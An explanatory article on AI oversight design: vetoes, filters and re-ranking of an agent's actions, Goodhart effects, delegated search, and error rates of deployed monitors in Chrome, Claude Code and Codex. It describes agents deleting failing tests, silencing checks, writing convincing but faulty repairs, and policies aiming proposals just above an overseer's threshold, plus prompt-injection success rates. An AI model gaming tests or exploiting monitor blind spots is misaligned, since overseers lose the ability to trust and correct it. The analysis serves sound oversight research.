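# Combining an AI policy's ranking of actions with an overseer's: vetoes, filters and re-ranking

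## Two rankings of the same actions

An AI system such as a coding agent or a robot controller usually has several possible actions and some way of ranking them. Developers often add a second judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, to catch bad choices before they take effect. Adding this judge is of little use unless it ranks the same actions differently. The system therefore needs a rule for choosing one action from two rankings. This rule affects, among other things, whether the system's mistakes or the second judge's mistakes get through.

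The *policy* is the system that proposes actions and gives each one a probability or score. For a language model, an action can be a whole reply, a shell command or a change to a codebase. The *overseer* is the person, model or rule that judges the proposed actions. It is often a *reward model*, which is trained to predict how well people or tests would rate an output. The *candidate set* contains the actions the system considers at one decision, perhaps five out of millions of possible ones. *True value* is how good an action really is, which neither the policy's score nor the overseer's measures exactly.

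Overman and Bayati (2026) set up the problem in nearly these terms in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. In each situation, their agent makes a finite list of candidate actions and scores each one, and a panel of overseers then scores the same list. The list always includes a cautious default, called the *fallback action*, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The overseers never propose actions, so they cannot fix a decision when the policy has left every good action off the list. A policy's *coverage* is how much probability it gives to the good actions that a selector would need to find.

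### Why the rankings differ

The policy and the overseer often have different information. Overman and Bayati tested their method on 300 real software issues. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could read the project's files, write a patch and run the tests. Each of the ten overseers, all calls to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, received the patch and four Python files picked at random from the project. Such an overseer may flag a harmless patch because it lacks the file needed to understand it. An overseer can also have information that the agent lacks, such as hidden tests.

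The agent and the overseer can also have different aims. In the same experiment, half the time the agent had a secret instruction to plant a security hole in its most thorough patch. Aims can also differ without a malicious instruction. When Overman and Bayati moved to text-based adventure games, the agent scored actions by their usefulness in the game, while separate overseers scored them for harm, honesty, fairness and similar concerns.

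Two imperfect measures will make different errors even with the same information and the same aim. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, measured how much the rankings can differ. They collected five answers to each prompt from five language models, scored them with a reward model, and kept only the prompts with clearly separated scores. Then they computed the probability another model assigned to each answer, averaged over the answer's length so that short answers had no advantage. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, ranked the reward model's highest-scoring answer first on 29 percent of the test prompts, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

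Training on the reward model's rankings barely changed this figure, which ended between 28 and 30 percent across four training methods. Agreement over the whole order improved a little. The answers came from other models, so the numbers do not measure how an overseer would rank the policy's own attempts. But they are a reason not to assume that a policy trained on an overseer's preferences shares the overseer's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) had earlier found that most leading models trained on preferences gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer less than 60 percent of the time.

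This is partly because such training usually penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. In the analysis by Haldar and colleagues, the trained policy is sure to follow the overseer's order only if this penalty is small enough that the training signal outweighs the starting model's contrary preferences.

### Four selection rules

Write p(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, and s(a) for the overseer's score. Let t be the lowest score the overseer accepts, and w a weight on the overseer's opinion. The four designs are then:

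| Design | Selection rule |
|---|---|
| Veto | Carry out the policy's chosen action a if s(a) ≥ t; otherwise carry out the fallback action. |
| Candidate filter | Remove every candidate with s(a) < t; the policy chooses among the rest. |
| Overseer re-ranking | Carry out the candidate with the highest s(a). |
| Joint re-ranking | Carry out the candidate with the highest log p(a) + w·s(a), or sample candidates in proportion to p(a)·exp(w·s(a)). |

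The veto and the filter use the overseer's score only to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, so an action that barely passes counts the same as one with a perfect score. The two re-ranking designs also use the order or size of the scores.

Similar designs appear elsewhere under other names. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for controllers that must never take an unsafe action, calls the veto "action replacement" and the candidate filter "action masking". In its two-case formula for action replacement, the controller takes the action drawn from the policy if that action passes a safety check, and a safe replacement otherwise. A veto can also allow another try. In *OSGuard* (2026), a computer-using agent whose action is blocked gets a short explanation and proposes a revised action.

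The best-known form of overseer re-ranking is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Overman and Bayati's joint rule picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own score and Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for the action is from its score for the fallback. The weight λ sets how much the overseers' scores count.

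### A failing build

Suppose a coding agent has to get a software project building again after an automated test starts to fail. It has six candidate actions. The overseer reads the proposed change but does not run the software, and it accepts scores of 0.5 or more. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Action | First policy's probability | Second policy's probability | Overseer's score | True value |
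|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the failing test | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −5 |
| B: correct repair | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 10 |
| C: narrow workaround | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 4 |
| D: convincing repair that leaves the fault | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −8 |
| E: ask the user (the fallback action) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1 |
| F: setting that silences the check | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | −6 |

The two policies differ only in B and F. The second gives less probability to the correct repair and more to silencing the check. Without an overseer, either policy picks A, which has the highest probability (0.40) in both columns. The build then passes, but the fault remains and the project has lost the test that would have revealed it.

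This overseer's scores depend on what it can see. A deleted test is easy to notice in a list of changes. A correct repair may change several files and look riskier than a tidy workaround, and a setting that turns off a check can look like routine configuration.

Real coding agents take shortcuts much like these. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which an agent can easily cheat by writing the expected answers into its code or by editing the test files. They saw explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists behaviours close to F and C in software tasks: altering the test machinery when the software needs fixing, and writing code that fits only the visible tests. Something like D appears in *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks ranging from file parsers to operating system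 kernels. Some agents built features that worked separately but not together. Others stored the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing a real implementation.

### False acceptance and false rejection

An overseer that accepts or rejects actions can make a *false acceptance*, by passing a bad action, or a *false rejection*, by blocking a good one. With the threshold at 0.5, the overseer in the example rejects only A. It makes two false acceptances, D and F, and no false rejections.

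A stricter threshold trades one error for the other. A threshold above 0.55 removes F, and one above 0.60 also removes B, the best action available, while D still passes. To block D, the threshold would have to exceed 0.95, at which point the overseer rejects everything, including asking the user. No threshold can keep B and block D, because the overseer scores D higher. Moving the threshold helps only when the ranking is roughly right and the cut-off is in the wrong place.

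Some overseers can rule out one kind of error. The safety checks that Krasowski and colleagues study may reject a safe action, but they never pass an unsafe one. This guarantee requires a model that covers all of the system's possible safety-relevant behavior. Engineers can sometimes write such a model for a small aircraft or a robot arm. Nobody has one for the quality of code changes in general, so we should expect an overseer of coding agents to make both kinds of error.

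### Optimization pressure and Goodhart's law

The overseer's error rate matters, but so does how hard the system searches for high scores. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a procedure favours actions that score high on a given measure, including those that score high by error. Picking the highest-scoring of a thousand candidates applies far more pressure than accepting any action that scores above 0.5.

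The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the classic warning about this in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a pattern in past data tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The more familiar version of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

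They call the most basic kind regressional. If a score equals true value plus random noise, a candidate with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a lucky error, so it tends to be worse than it looks. Any inexact measure has this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the effect for bell-shaped distributions. If the noise varies as much as the true value does, half of a candidate's advantage in score is, on average, noise. Searching harder still helps in this case, but by less than the scores suggest.

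El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing too far depends on the tail of the error, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Optimizing too far is merely useless with some tails and harmful with others. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which exceptional true value is more common than exceptional error and selecting an ever smaller top fraction by score remains useful.

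The other three variants do not depend on random noise. In the extremal variant, selection reaches unusual cases where the old link between score and value no longer holds. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link. For example, the failing test's result gave information about the code, and deleting the test removes that result. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Action D could be an honest mistake or a repair the policy shaped to get past review, and the overseer gives it 0.95 in both cases.

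Researchers use the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* to measure how far a selection procedure has moved the distribution of executed actions from the policy's own. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, averaged using the new probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means no change. A system that always carries out one action with original probability p has moved ln(1/p) nats, which is about 1.4 for an action at 0.25 and 3.0 for one at 0.05. In the build example, always asking the user (E) and always applying the convincing but faulty repair (D) are both 3.0 nats from either policy, although their true values are 1 and −8, because KL divergence measures the size of a change and not whether it was a good one.

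A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) brings pressure, Goodhart's law and KL divergence together. A policy can produce three outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third output is the worst of the three and gets the highest score. Now sample outputs in proportion to the policy's probability times exp(w × score), and raise the weight w:

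| Weight w | Share of the rare bad output | Average acceptability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 | 0 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.55 | 2.30 |

When w is small, the reward model helps, mainly by shifting the policy from the second output to the better first one. At larger w, the small scoring error at the top dominates. As w grows without limit, average acceptability falls to 0.40, far below its level without the reward model.

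*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the term "optimization pressure" for this kind of weight, which sets how much a proxy reward counts against a penalty for KL divergence. Its "Goldilocks' Law" is the result that limited pressure can improve on the starting performance even where unlimited pressure would be disastrous. *Overoptimization* starts at the point past which a higher score comes with lower true value. In the table, that point lies somewhere between weights of 10 and 200, but it can't be found from the reward model's scores alone because their average rises throughout.

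KL divergence is a fair measure of optimization pressure only within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, took far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve true value and to overshoot its peak. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without any optimization.

### How the policy chooses, and whether it learns

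A policy may always take its top action, or it may sample, drawing each action with the probability it assigns. Overman and Bayati assume an agent that would take its top-scored action, while the veto formula in Krasowski and colleagues starts from a sampled one. In the build example, if both policies take their top action, both delete the test, for a true value of −5. If they sample, each deletes the test 40 percent of the time. The first policy then averages 0.15 and the second −2.25, because the second shifts probability from the correct repair to the silenced check.

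A system that builds its candidate set by sampling a few outputs from the policy will often miss low-probability actions, whether they are very good or very bad.

Whether the policy is fixed or still learning changes which of the overseer's errors do damage. A fixed policy keeps proposing the same mix of actions however often the overseer intervenes. If the overseer chooses among the policy's candidates, a badly overrated action can be chosen whenever it is one of them, however rarely the policy proposes it. When the policy learns from the overseer's scores, what it learns also depends on how likely it is to produce each output. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified kind of policy that scoring errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have almost no effect over a given stretch of training. Some errors even help. If the policy is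 much more likely to produce a mediocre output than an excellent one, an accurate middling score can keep it at the mediocre output for a very long time, while a score that is too low pushes it away from that output.

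## Vetoing the action the policy has chosen

A veto requires less of the overseer than the other three designs, because the overseer only has to accept or reject a single action. After a rejection, the system can carry out a fallback action, halt, refer the decision to a person, or get another action from the policy. If the system keeps getting new actions until the overseer accepts one, the veto works much like a candidate filter.

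Engineers use the veto, as action replacement, in controllers for drones, cars and power grids. In slightly simplified notation, the formula that Krasowski and colleagues give for it is:

executed action = a if φ(state, a) = 1, and ψ(state) otherwise

Here a is the action the policy drew, φ is a safety check that equals 1 for actions it can verify, and the replacement function ψ supplies the substitute. Because ψ depends on the state and not on a, the substitute may have nothing to do with the purpose of a.

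The two main kinds of replacement function in the literature either draw a safe action at random or hand over to a failsafe controller that steers the system to safety. A person can also take the failsafe controller's role. Random replacement requires the system to compute the set of safe actions on the spot, so where that takes too long, only the failsafe can be used. Ceusters and colleagues (2023) compared the two in power systems and found that the failsafe version performed better. Some designs stay closer to the action the policy chose. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) had the policy submit a ranked list, and the system carried out the highest-ranked safe action. Shao and colleagues (2021) tried random variations on the rejected action, took the safe one closest to the original, and used the failsafe only if none was safe.

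### What the fallback is worth

In the build example, both policies' first choice is to delete the failing test (A). The overseer rejects this, so the system asks the user (E) instead, which raises the true value from −5 to 1. The first policy gives the correct repair far more probability than the second does, but the outcome is the same because neither policy gets to propose its second choice.

If the policies sample their actions, the veto raises the first policy's average from 0.15 to 2.55 and the second's from −2.25 to 0.15, a gain of 2.4 for each. The gain from each rejected action is its probability multiplied by the difference between the fallback's true value and the action's. Here that is 0.40 × (1 − (−5)) = 2.4.

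The effect of a veto therefore depends on the fallback as well as on the overseer's accuracy. Suppose that no user is available, and that the fallback is to leave the build broken on the day of a release, with a true value of −7. Vetoing A then makes the outcome worse by 2, even though the overseer judges A correctly. The fallback also determines how much value a false rejection loses. Blocking the correct repair loses 9 if the system then asks the user, and 17 if it leaves the build broken. An overseer should reject an action when its expected true value, given the score, is lower than the fallback's, so a threshold that suits one fallback can be badly wrong for another.

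A fallback must also still be safe when the system needs it. Stopping is safe for a robot arm in an empty room, but not for a drone in flight or for a coding agent halfway through moving a database. An overseer that judges each step in isolation can approve a series of harmless-looking steps that lead to a state where every option is bad, including the fallback. The safety checks that Krasowski and colleagues describe address this by passing an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and leaves at least one verified action available.

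### The fallback as a threat

Much of the political science research on vetoes concerns the fallback, meaning what happens after a veto. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single figure to the voters. If they reject it, a budget fixed by law applies. The worse this fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget the official can get approved. For example, a voter whose ideal budget is 10 million dollars, and who dislikes overshooting as much as undershooting, will accept up to 14 million if rejection means 6 million, and up to 20 million if rejection means no budget at all.

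School districts in Oregon provided a test. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its budget often got little or no money from the levy. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

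The same can happen to an overseer that compares each proposal with the fallback rather than with a fixed standard. A person reviewing code under a deadline may well do this. If rejection means a missed release, a poor change only has to be better than no change to be approved, and a policy that learns to predict the reviewer's verdicts can exploit this.

A well-chosen fallback, the decision that takes effect after a veto, can make the veto much more effective. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) studies a proposer who knows which decision is right and an overseer who does not. Suppose the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, the proposer always wants to go 0.1 too high, and the overseer sets the fallback at 0.9. When the right number is 0.3, the proposer asks for 0.4. The overseer knows about the bias, so they infer that 0.3 is right and accept 0.4, which is much closer to it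 than 0.9 is. The overseer rejects anything above 0.9, so the result is the same as if they had promised in advance to accept everything up to 0.9. Mylovanov proved that, under certain conditions on both sides' preferences, a veto with the right fallback can reproduce any outcome that such a promise could achieve.

This fallback is the most extreme decision the overseer is willing to see carried out, not a cautious one. Mylovanov also found that giving the overseer more options after a rejection tends to leave both the overseer and the proposer worse off, because an overseer that can substitute its own correction overrules too often and the proposer adapts. These results assume a proposer that reasons about the overseer's response, which a fixed policy does not do.

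### Where the pressure lies

Since the overseer supplies only a yes or a no, the policy's ranking still decides among all the actions the overseer would accept. The convincing repair that leaves the fault (D) has the overseer's highest score, 0.95, but a policy that samples carries it out 5 percent of the time with or without the veto. All the probability taken from A goes to the fallback, which rises from 5 to 45 percent. This change amounts to a KL divergence of about 0.99 nats, and none of it comes from favoring actions the overseer scores highly.

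The size of the overseer's mistakes therefore matters less than whether they lift a bad action over the threshold and how often the policy proposes that action. The setting that silences the check (F) scores only 0.55, but the second policy proposes it a quarter of the time, so the overseer's small mistake about F does more damage for this policy than its enormous mistake about D. A veto protects well against an overseer that wildly overrates rare actions, but badly against a policy that often proposes a bad action scoring just above the threshold.

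The policy still optimizes fully for its own ranking among the actions the overseer accepts. If it examines many candidates and proposes its favourite among those that will pass, the chosen action will be extreme by the policy's standards but ordinary by the overseer's. How much does the overseer lose by this?

### Delegated search

Economists study this question as delegation between a principal (here the overseer) and an agent (the policy). *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) describes a setting that closely resembles the veto, in which the principal can verify the project the agent chose but does not know which others were available. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) works out how much the principal loses by delegating the search instead of doing it directly.

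In the main model, the overseer first announces which proposals it will accept. The policy then draws n candidates, each with one value for the overseer and another for the policy, and proposes the acceptable candidate with the highest value for itself. The overseer sees only this proposal. If no candidate is acceptable, both get zero.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that, however badly the two sides' preferences conflict, the overseer can always choose a threshold that gives it, on average, at least half of what it would get by picking the best of the n candidates itself. If the two sides' values for a candidate are statistically independent and vary continuously, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. It approaches 74.5 percent for large n if the overseer can also see how much the policy values its proposal, and sets a higher threshold for proposals the policy values more.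 More elaborate exchanges between the two would not help, because an acceptance rule for single proposals can reproduce the outcome of any such exchange.

The proof uses *prophet inequalities*, results about a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each on the spot. The gambler knows how the prizes are distributed, but a prophet would know in advance which one is best. With a well-chosen threshold, a gambler who takes the first prize above it gets, on average, at least half of what the prophet would. Here the prizes are the policy's candidates, seen in order from its favourite down. The policy proposes the first candidate that meets the overseer's standard, just as the gambler takes the first prize above the threshold.

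An overseer can get at least half the expected value of the best candidate by vetoing every candidate that doesn't exceed a threshold θ, chosen so that the best candidate exceeds it half the time. The expected value of the best candidate is at most θ plus the sum of every candidate's expected excess over θ. Some candidate passes the veto half the time, which contributes at least θ/2. The overseer also gets a candidate's excess whenever no other candidate passes, which happens with probability at least one half, so this contributes at least half the sum of the expected excesses. The two contributions add up to at least half of the upper limit.

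In general, no threshold can guarantee the overseer more than half of what it would average by choosing for itself. Suppose a search almost always turns up ordinary candidates worth 1 and, one time in a hundred, also turns up a rare candidate worth 100. The policy prefers ordinary ones. If the overseer accepts everything, it gets 1. If it accepts only the rare candidate, it gets 100 one time in a hundred, which also averages 1. If it chose for itself, it would average 1.99. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, showed that randomized acceptance rules do better in some cases, but that the worst case stays at one half. They also extended the approach to choosing several items at once, such as hiring a team, with guarantees that depend on the constraints.

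### Four candidates

Typical cases can be much better than the worst one. Let there be four candidates whose values to the overseer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have no connection with the policy's preferences. An overseer that picked the best of the four would average 0.80. The results with a veto are:

| Lowest value accepted | Chance that something passes | Average value of what passes | Expected value |
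|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 94% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.78 | 63% | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 0.84 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.46 |

With a threshold of 0.5, all four candidates fail one time in sixteen. Otherwise, the policy's choice has a random value to the overseer between 0.5 and 1. The average is 15/16 × 0.75, or about 0.70, which is 88 percent of what the overseer could get alone. The proofs of the 63 and 50 percent guarantees use thresholds of 0.78 and 0.84, respectively. Those are safe choices when little else is known, but here they send the system to its worthless fallback far too often.

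If the fallback is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the overseer can raise the threshold to about 0.67 and average 0.77, close to the 0.80 it would get alone.

The overseer also needs to know how many candidates the policy has examined. With twenty candidates, a threshold of 0.5 yields an average of only 0.75, while a threshold of 0.83 yields 0.89. But if the overseer sets the threshold at 0.83 and the policy has examined only four candidates, the average drops to 0.48. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing the amount of search matters more than knowing how highly the policy rates its proposal.

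The delegated search result depends on the policy using the announced acceptance rule when it chooses what to propose. A policy that always proposes the action it ranks highest, like those in the build example, has half its proposals rejected at a threshold of 0.5. The expected value is then 0.375, which is worse than with no veto. Developers who cite the result in favour of a veto should check that the policy has access to the rule and can search among the actions it allows.

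A proposer that does not know what will pass may do better to offer a choice. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020), a proposer wants a policy change of size 1, a veto leaves the change at 0, and only the vetoer knows which size it would like best. If small changes are more likely to be the vetoer's ideal than large ones, the proposer's best plan is to let the vetoer pick anything between 0 and 1. The proposer offers a narrower choice when the vetoer is more likely to share its preferences, because it has less reason to fear a veto. If an AI policy offered its overseer such a menu, the overseer would be choosing among candidates, which a plain veto does not allow.

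### Values the overseer cannot see

The half guarantee requires the overseer to know a proposal's value when it sees the proposal. Bechtel and Dughmi defend this assumption for cases where evidence comes with the proposal, such as a job applicant's CV or a detailed analysis of a merger. The assumption is much harder to defend for code. In the build example, the overseer sees the change and still gives the faulty repair 0.95. With such an overseer, the guarantee applies only to the overseer's scores, and the true value of the chosen action can be anything.

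In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) studied an overseer that cannot verify the values of actions and can only permit or forbid kinds of action in advance, such as by letting a coding agent edit source files but not tests. In one of their examples, adapted to ten actions, each action has a one in ten chance of being worth nearly 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The policy has a fixed order of preference that outweighs any difference in value, so whatever the overseer permits, the policy takes its favourite permitted action, which is worth about 0.1 on average. An overseer that could see the values would average about 0.65, and the gap widens as the number of actions grows.

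Such rules can still be useful. If the overseer knows how strongly the policy is biased toward each action, and the actions' values are independent, then forbidding every action above some level of bias, as a spending limit does, achieves at least a third of the value that the best possible list of permitted actions could. But that third can be far less than half the value of the best action.

The overseer may instead spend resources inspecting the proposal, for example by running a long test suite. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) gives each inspection a cost and allows the policy to misreport values. Inspecting every proposal then guarantees no fixed share of the best achievable result, because if the cost is high enough, it is better to take an option unseen. Searching without the policy's help guarantees no fixed share either, since the overseer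 may make many costly inspections before finding the one good option that the policy could have pointed out. If consulting the policy is free, the overseer can either inspect the policy's single proposal or take the option with the highest expected value unseen, and the better of these two plans secures at least a third of the best achievable result, or at least half when every inspection costs the same. For an AI overseer, this favours a veto where inspections are conclusive and have a low cost.

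### A policy that controls its own candidates

The n candidates in the delegated search model are independent draws that the policy cannot influence, but a language model writes its own candidates. If it can shape them freely, it can aim just above the threshold, so in the four-candidate case an overseer with a threshold of 0.5 would get little more than 0.5. The policy can also leave out good options. The guarantee is relative to the best candidate the policy examined, so if all the candidates were poor, the overseer would be guaranteed only half the value of the best of them.

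To set its threshold, the overseer also has to know what the candidates are typically like. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note in their survey, *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, that without this knowledge, no acceptance rule for a single policy guarantees any fixed share of the value of the overseer's own best choice. The overseer can use past decisions to help estimate this. Competition between agents can also help. In work by Shin and colleagues (2023) that the survey describes, several agents each make a proposal and only the winner gains anything, so an agent that holds back its good candidates risks losing to another. How much the overseer gains depends on what the agents know and how similar they are, and the models do not cover copies of one policy that share aims.

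### One catastrophic acceptance

The bound concerns averages and assumes that no action is worth less than a rejection, but real mistakes can be much worse than doing nothing. Suppose each of the four candidates has a one in ten chance of a hidden flaw that makes it worth −10 but doesn't affect the score the overseer sees. At a threshold of 0.5, the average falls from 0.70 to −0.30, so an overseer that rejected everything would do better. Raising the threshold would not make an accepted proposal less likely to be flawed.

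Some theoretical work supports using a veto when mistakes are serious. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, found that a veto is optimal if the principal is more averse than the agent to risk in options other than the status quo, and the agent wants the same thing whatever the circumstances. But a veto limits risk only when the overseer rejects the right proposals.

Vetoing can be much less reliable when the policy prefers flawed actions. With four candidates, the system carries out a flawed action in about 9 percent of decisions if the policy is indifferent to the flaw, and in 19 percent if it prefers flawed candidates. With twenty candidates and the same preference, the figure is 64 percent, although the overseer is no worse at judging any single candidate. An overseer's false acceptance rate on randomly chosen actions can therefore badly understate the danger,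 so developers need to measure it on the actions the policy would propose.

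## What vetoes cost in deployed agents

Since late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a veto to a publicly available agent. A second model checks an action before the agent carries it out, and if it rejects the action, the agent can usually try again.

A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, oversees Google's web-browsing agent in Chrome. Parker (2025) describes it in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, and Google Cloud lists it among the protections for Chrome's "auto browse" feature. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier makes decisions that used to go to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar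 feature called Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report how well it works in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, and OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, gives the detailed rules.

| | Chrome's critic | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer receives | Metadata about the proposed action, but no unfiltered web content | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | A short transcript: the user's messages, the agent's updates, tool calls and their outputs |
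| What it rejects | Actions that do not serve the user's goal | Destructive actions, data leaks, weakened security, and risky steps the user did not authorize | Data leaks, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security, irreversible destruction |
| What the agent gets after a rejection | Feedback for a new plan | The reason, and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block | The reason, and an instruction to find a materially safer path or ask the user |
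| When a person steps in | After repeated failures, and before steps such as purchases, sign-ins and visits to banking sites | After 3 rejections in a row or 20 in a session | When the agent asks, or after 3 rejections in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The companies disagree about how much information the overseer should get. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Without them, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer gets the tool outputs and can run read-only checks, but it does not get the agent's hidden reasoning.

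Many actions never reach these overseers. Claude Code reads and edits files inside the project without calling the classifier. Codex works in a *sandbox*, which limits the files and network connections it can use, and the reviewer judges only requests to go outside the sandbox. In the build example, deleting the failing test changes only the project, so Codex would do it without a review, and so would Claude Code if it made the change as a file edit. Both vetoes guard against serious or irreversible damage but do little about bad code.

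### Published error rates

Parker gives no error rates for Chrome's critic. Anthropic reports them for both stages of its classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking, so it flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions. The second stage reasons about only the flagged actions. This cuts false rejections to 0.4 percent but raises the share of real "overeager" actions that get through from 6.6 to 17 percent. Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test on, so 17 percent means about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

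Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved. It caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3 percent of synthetic *prompt injections*, attacks that hide instructions in content the agent reads. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration of everyday use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which rejects 7. The agent finds another way in 4 of those cases and stops to ask the user in the other 3.

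Error rates like these can vary greatly with the workload. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear target, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" when some of them belong to colleagues. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 of them (81 percent) through. Of those 115, 51 were file edits that never reached the classifier. The classifier missed 70 percent of the unsafe actions it judged and rejected 32 percent of the safe ones. The agent safely completed 32.8 percent of tasks with auto mode and 29.7 percent without it.

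Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that after such changes, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded with permission checks off, so most of this resistance came from the models themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

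### False rejections over a long task

A small error rate per action can become a large one per task. If the overseer rejects a fraction f of good actions and any rejection ends the task, the chance that a task of n good steps stops wrongly is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False rejections per good action | Tasks of 50 steps that stop wrongly | Tasks of 200 steps that stop wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 98% |
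| 0.4% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.07% | 3% | 13% |

The 0.4 percent row uses Anthropic's published rate. The last row uses the share of all Codex actions that Auto-review rejects, including correct rejections, so it somewhat overstates wrongful rejections for Codex. To keep wrongful stops below 5 percent in a 50-step task, an overseer must reject no more than one good action in 1,000.

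The formula assumes that false rejections occur at random steps. In practice they probably cluster, because some tasks involve many actions that look dangerous. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains an overseer for tool-using agents, sorted that overseer's false rejections by cause. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 44 percent, and another 26 percent came from suspicious situations that the agent had handled safely. With clustering, fewer tasks fail, but some kinds of task become almost impossible. If the overseer rejects 20 percent of good actions in a tenth of all tasks and none elsewhere, the average is still 2 percent. Only about 10 percent of 50-step tasks then stop wrongly, including nearly every task of the affected kind.

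Neither Claude Code nor Codex ends a task at the first rejection. Suppose the overseer wrongly rejects 2 percent of good actions. If every wrong rejection ended the task, 64 percent of 50-step tasks would stop wrongly. If the agent finds an acceptable alternative half the time, roughly the recovery rate that Trębacz and colleagues report, that share falls to about 40 percent.

How often a person is called in also depends on how rejections are counted. Claude Code allows 20 rejections per session, so a long enough session reaches the limit through false rejections alone. At a false rejection rate of 0.4 percent, this happens after about 5,000 checked actions. Codex counts rejections only among the last 50 reviews, so reaching its limit depends on how often the reviewer has recently objected rather than on the task's length.

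### How many rejections are correct

Even an accurate overseer can be wrong most of the times it rejects an action, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the overseer rejects 90 percent of harmful actions and 2 percent of good ones. In 100,000 actions, it rejects 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of its 2,088 rejections, about 4 percent, are correct.

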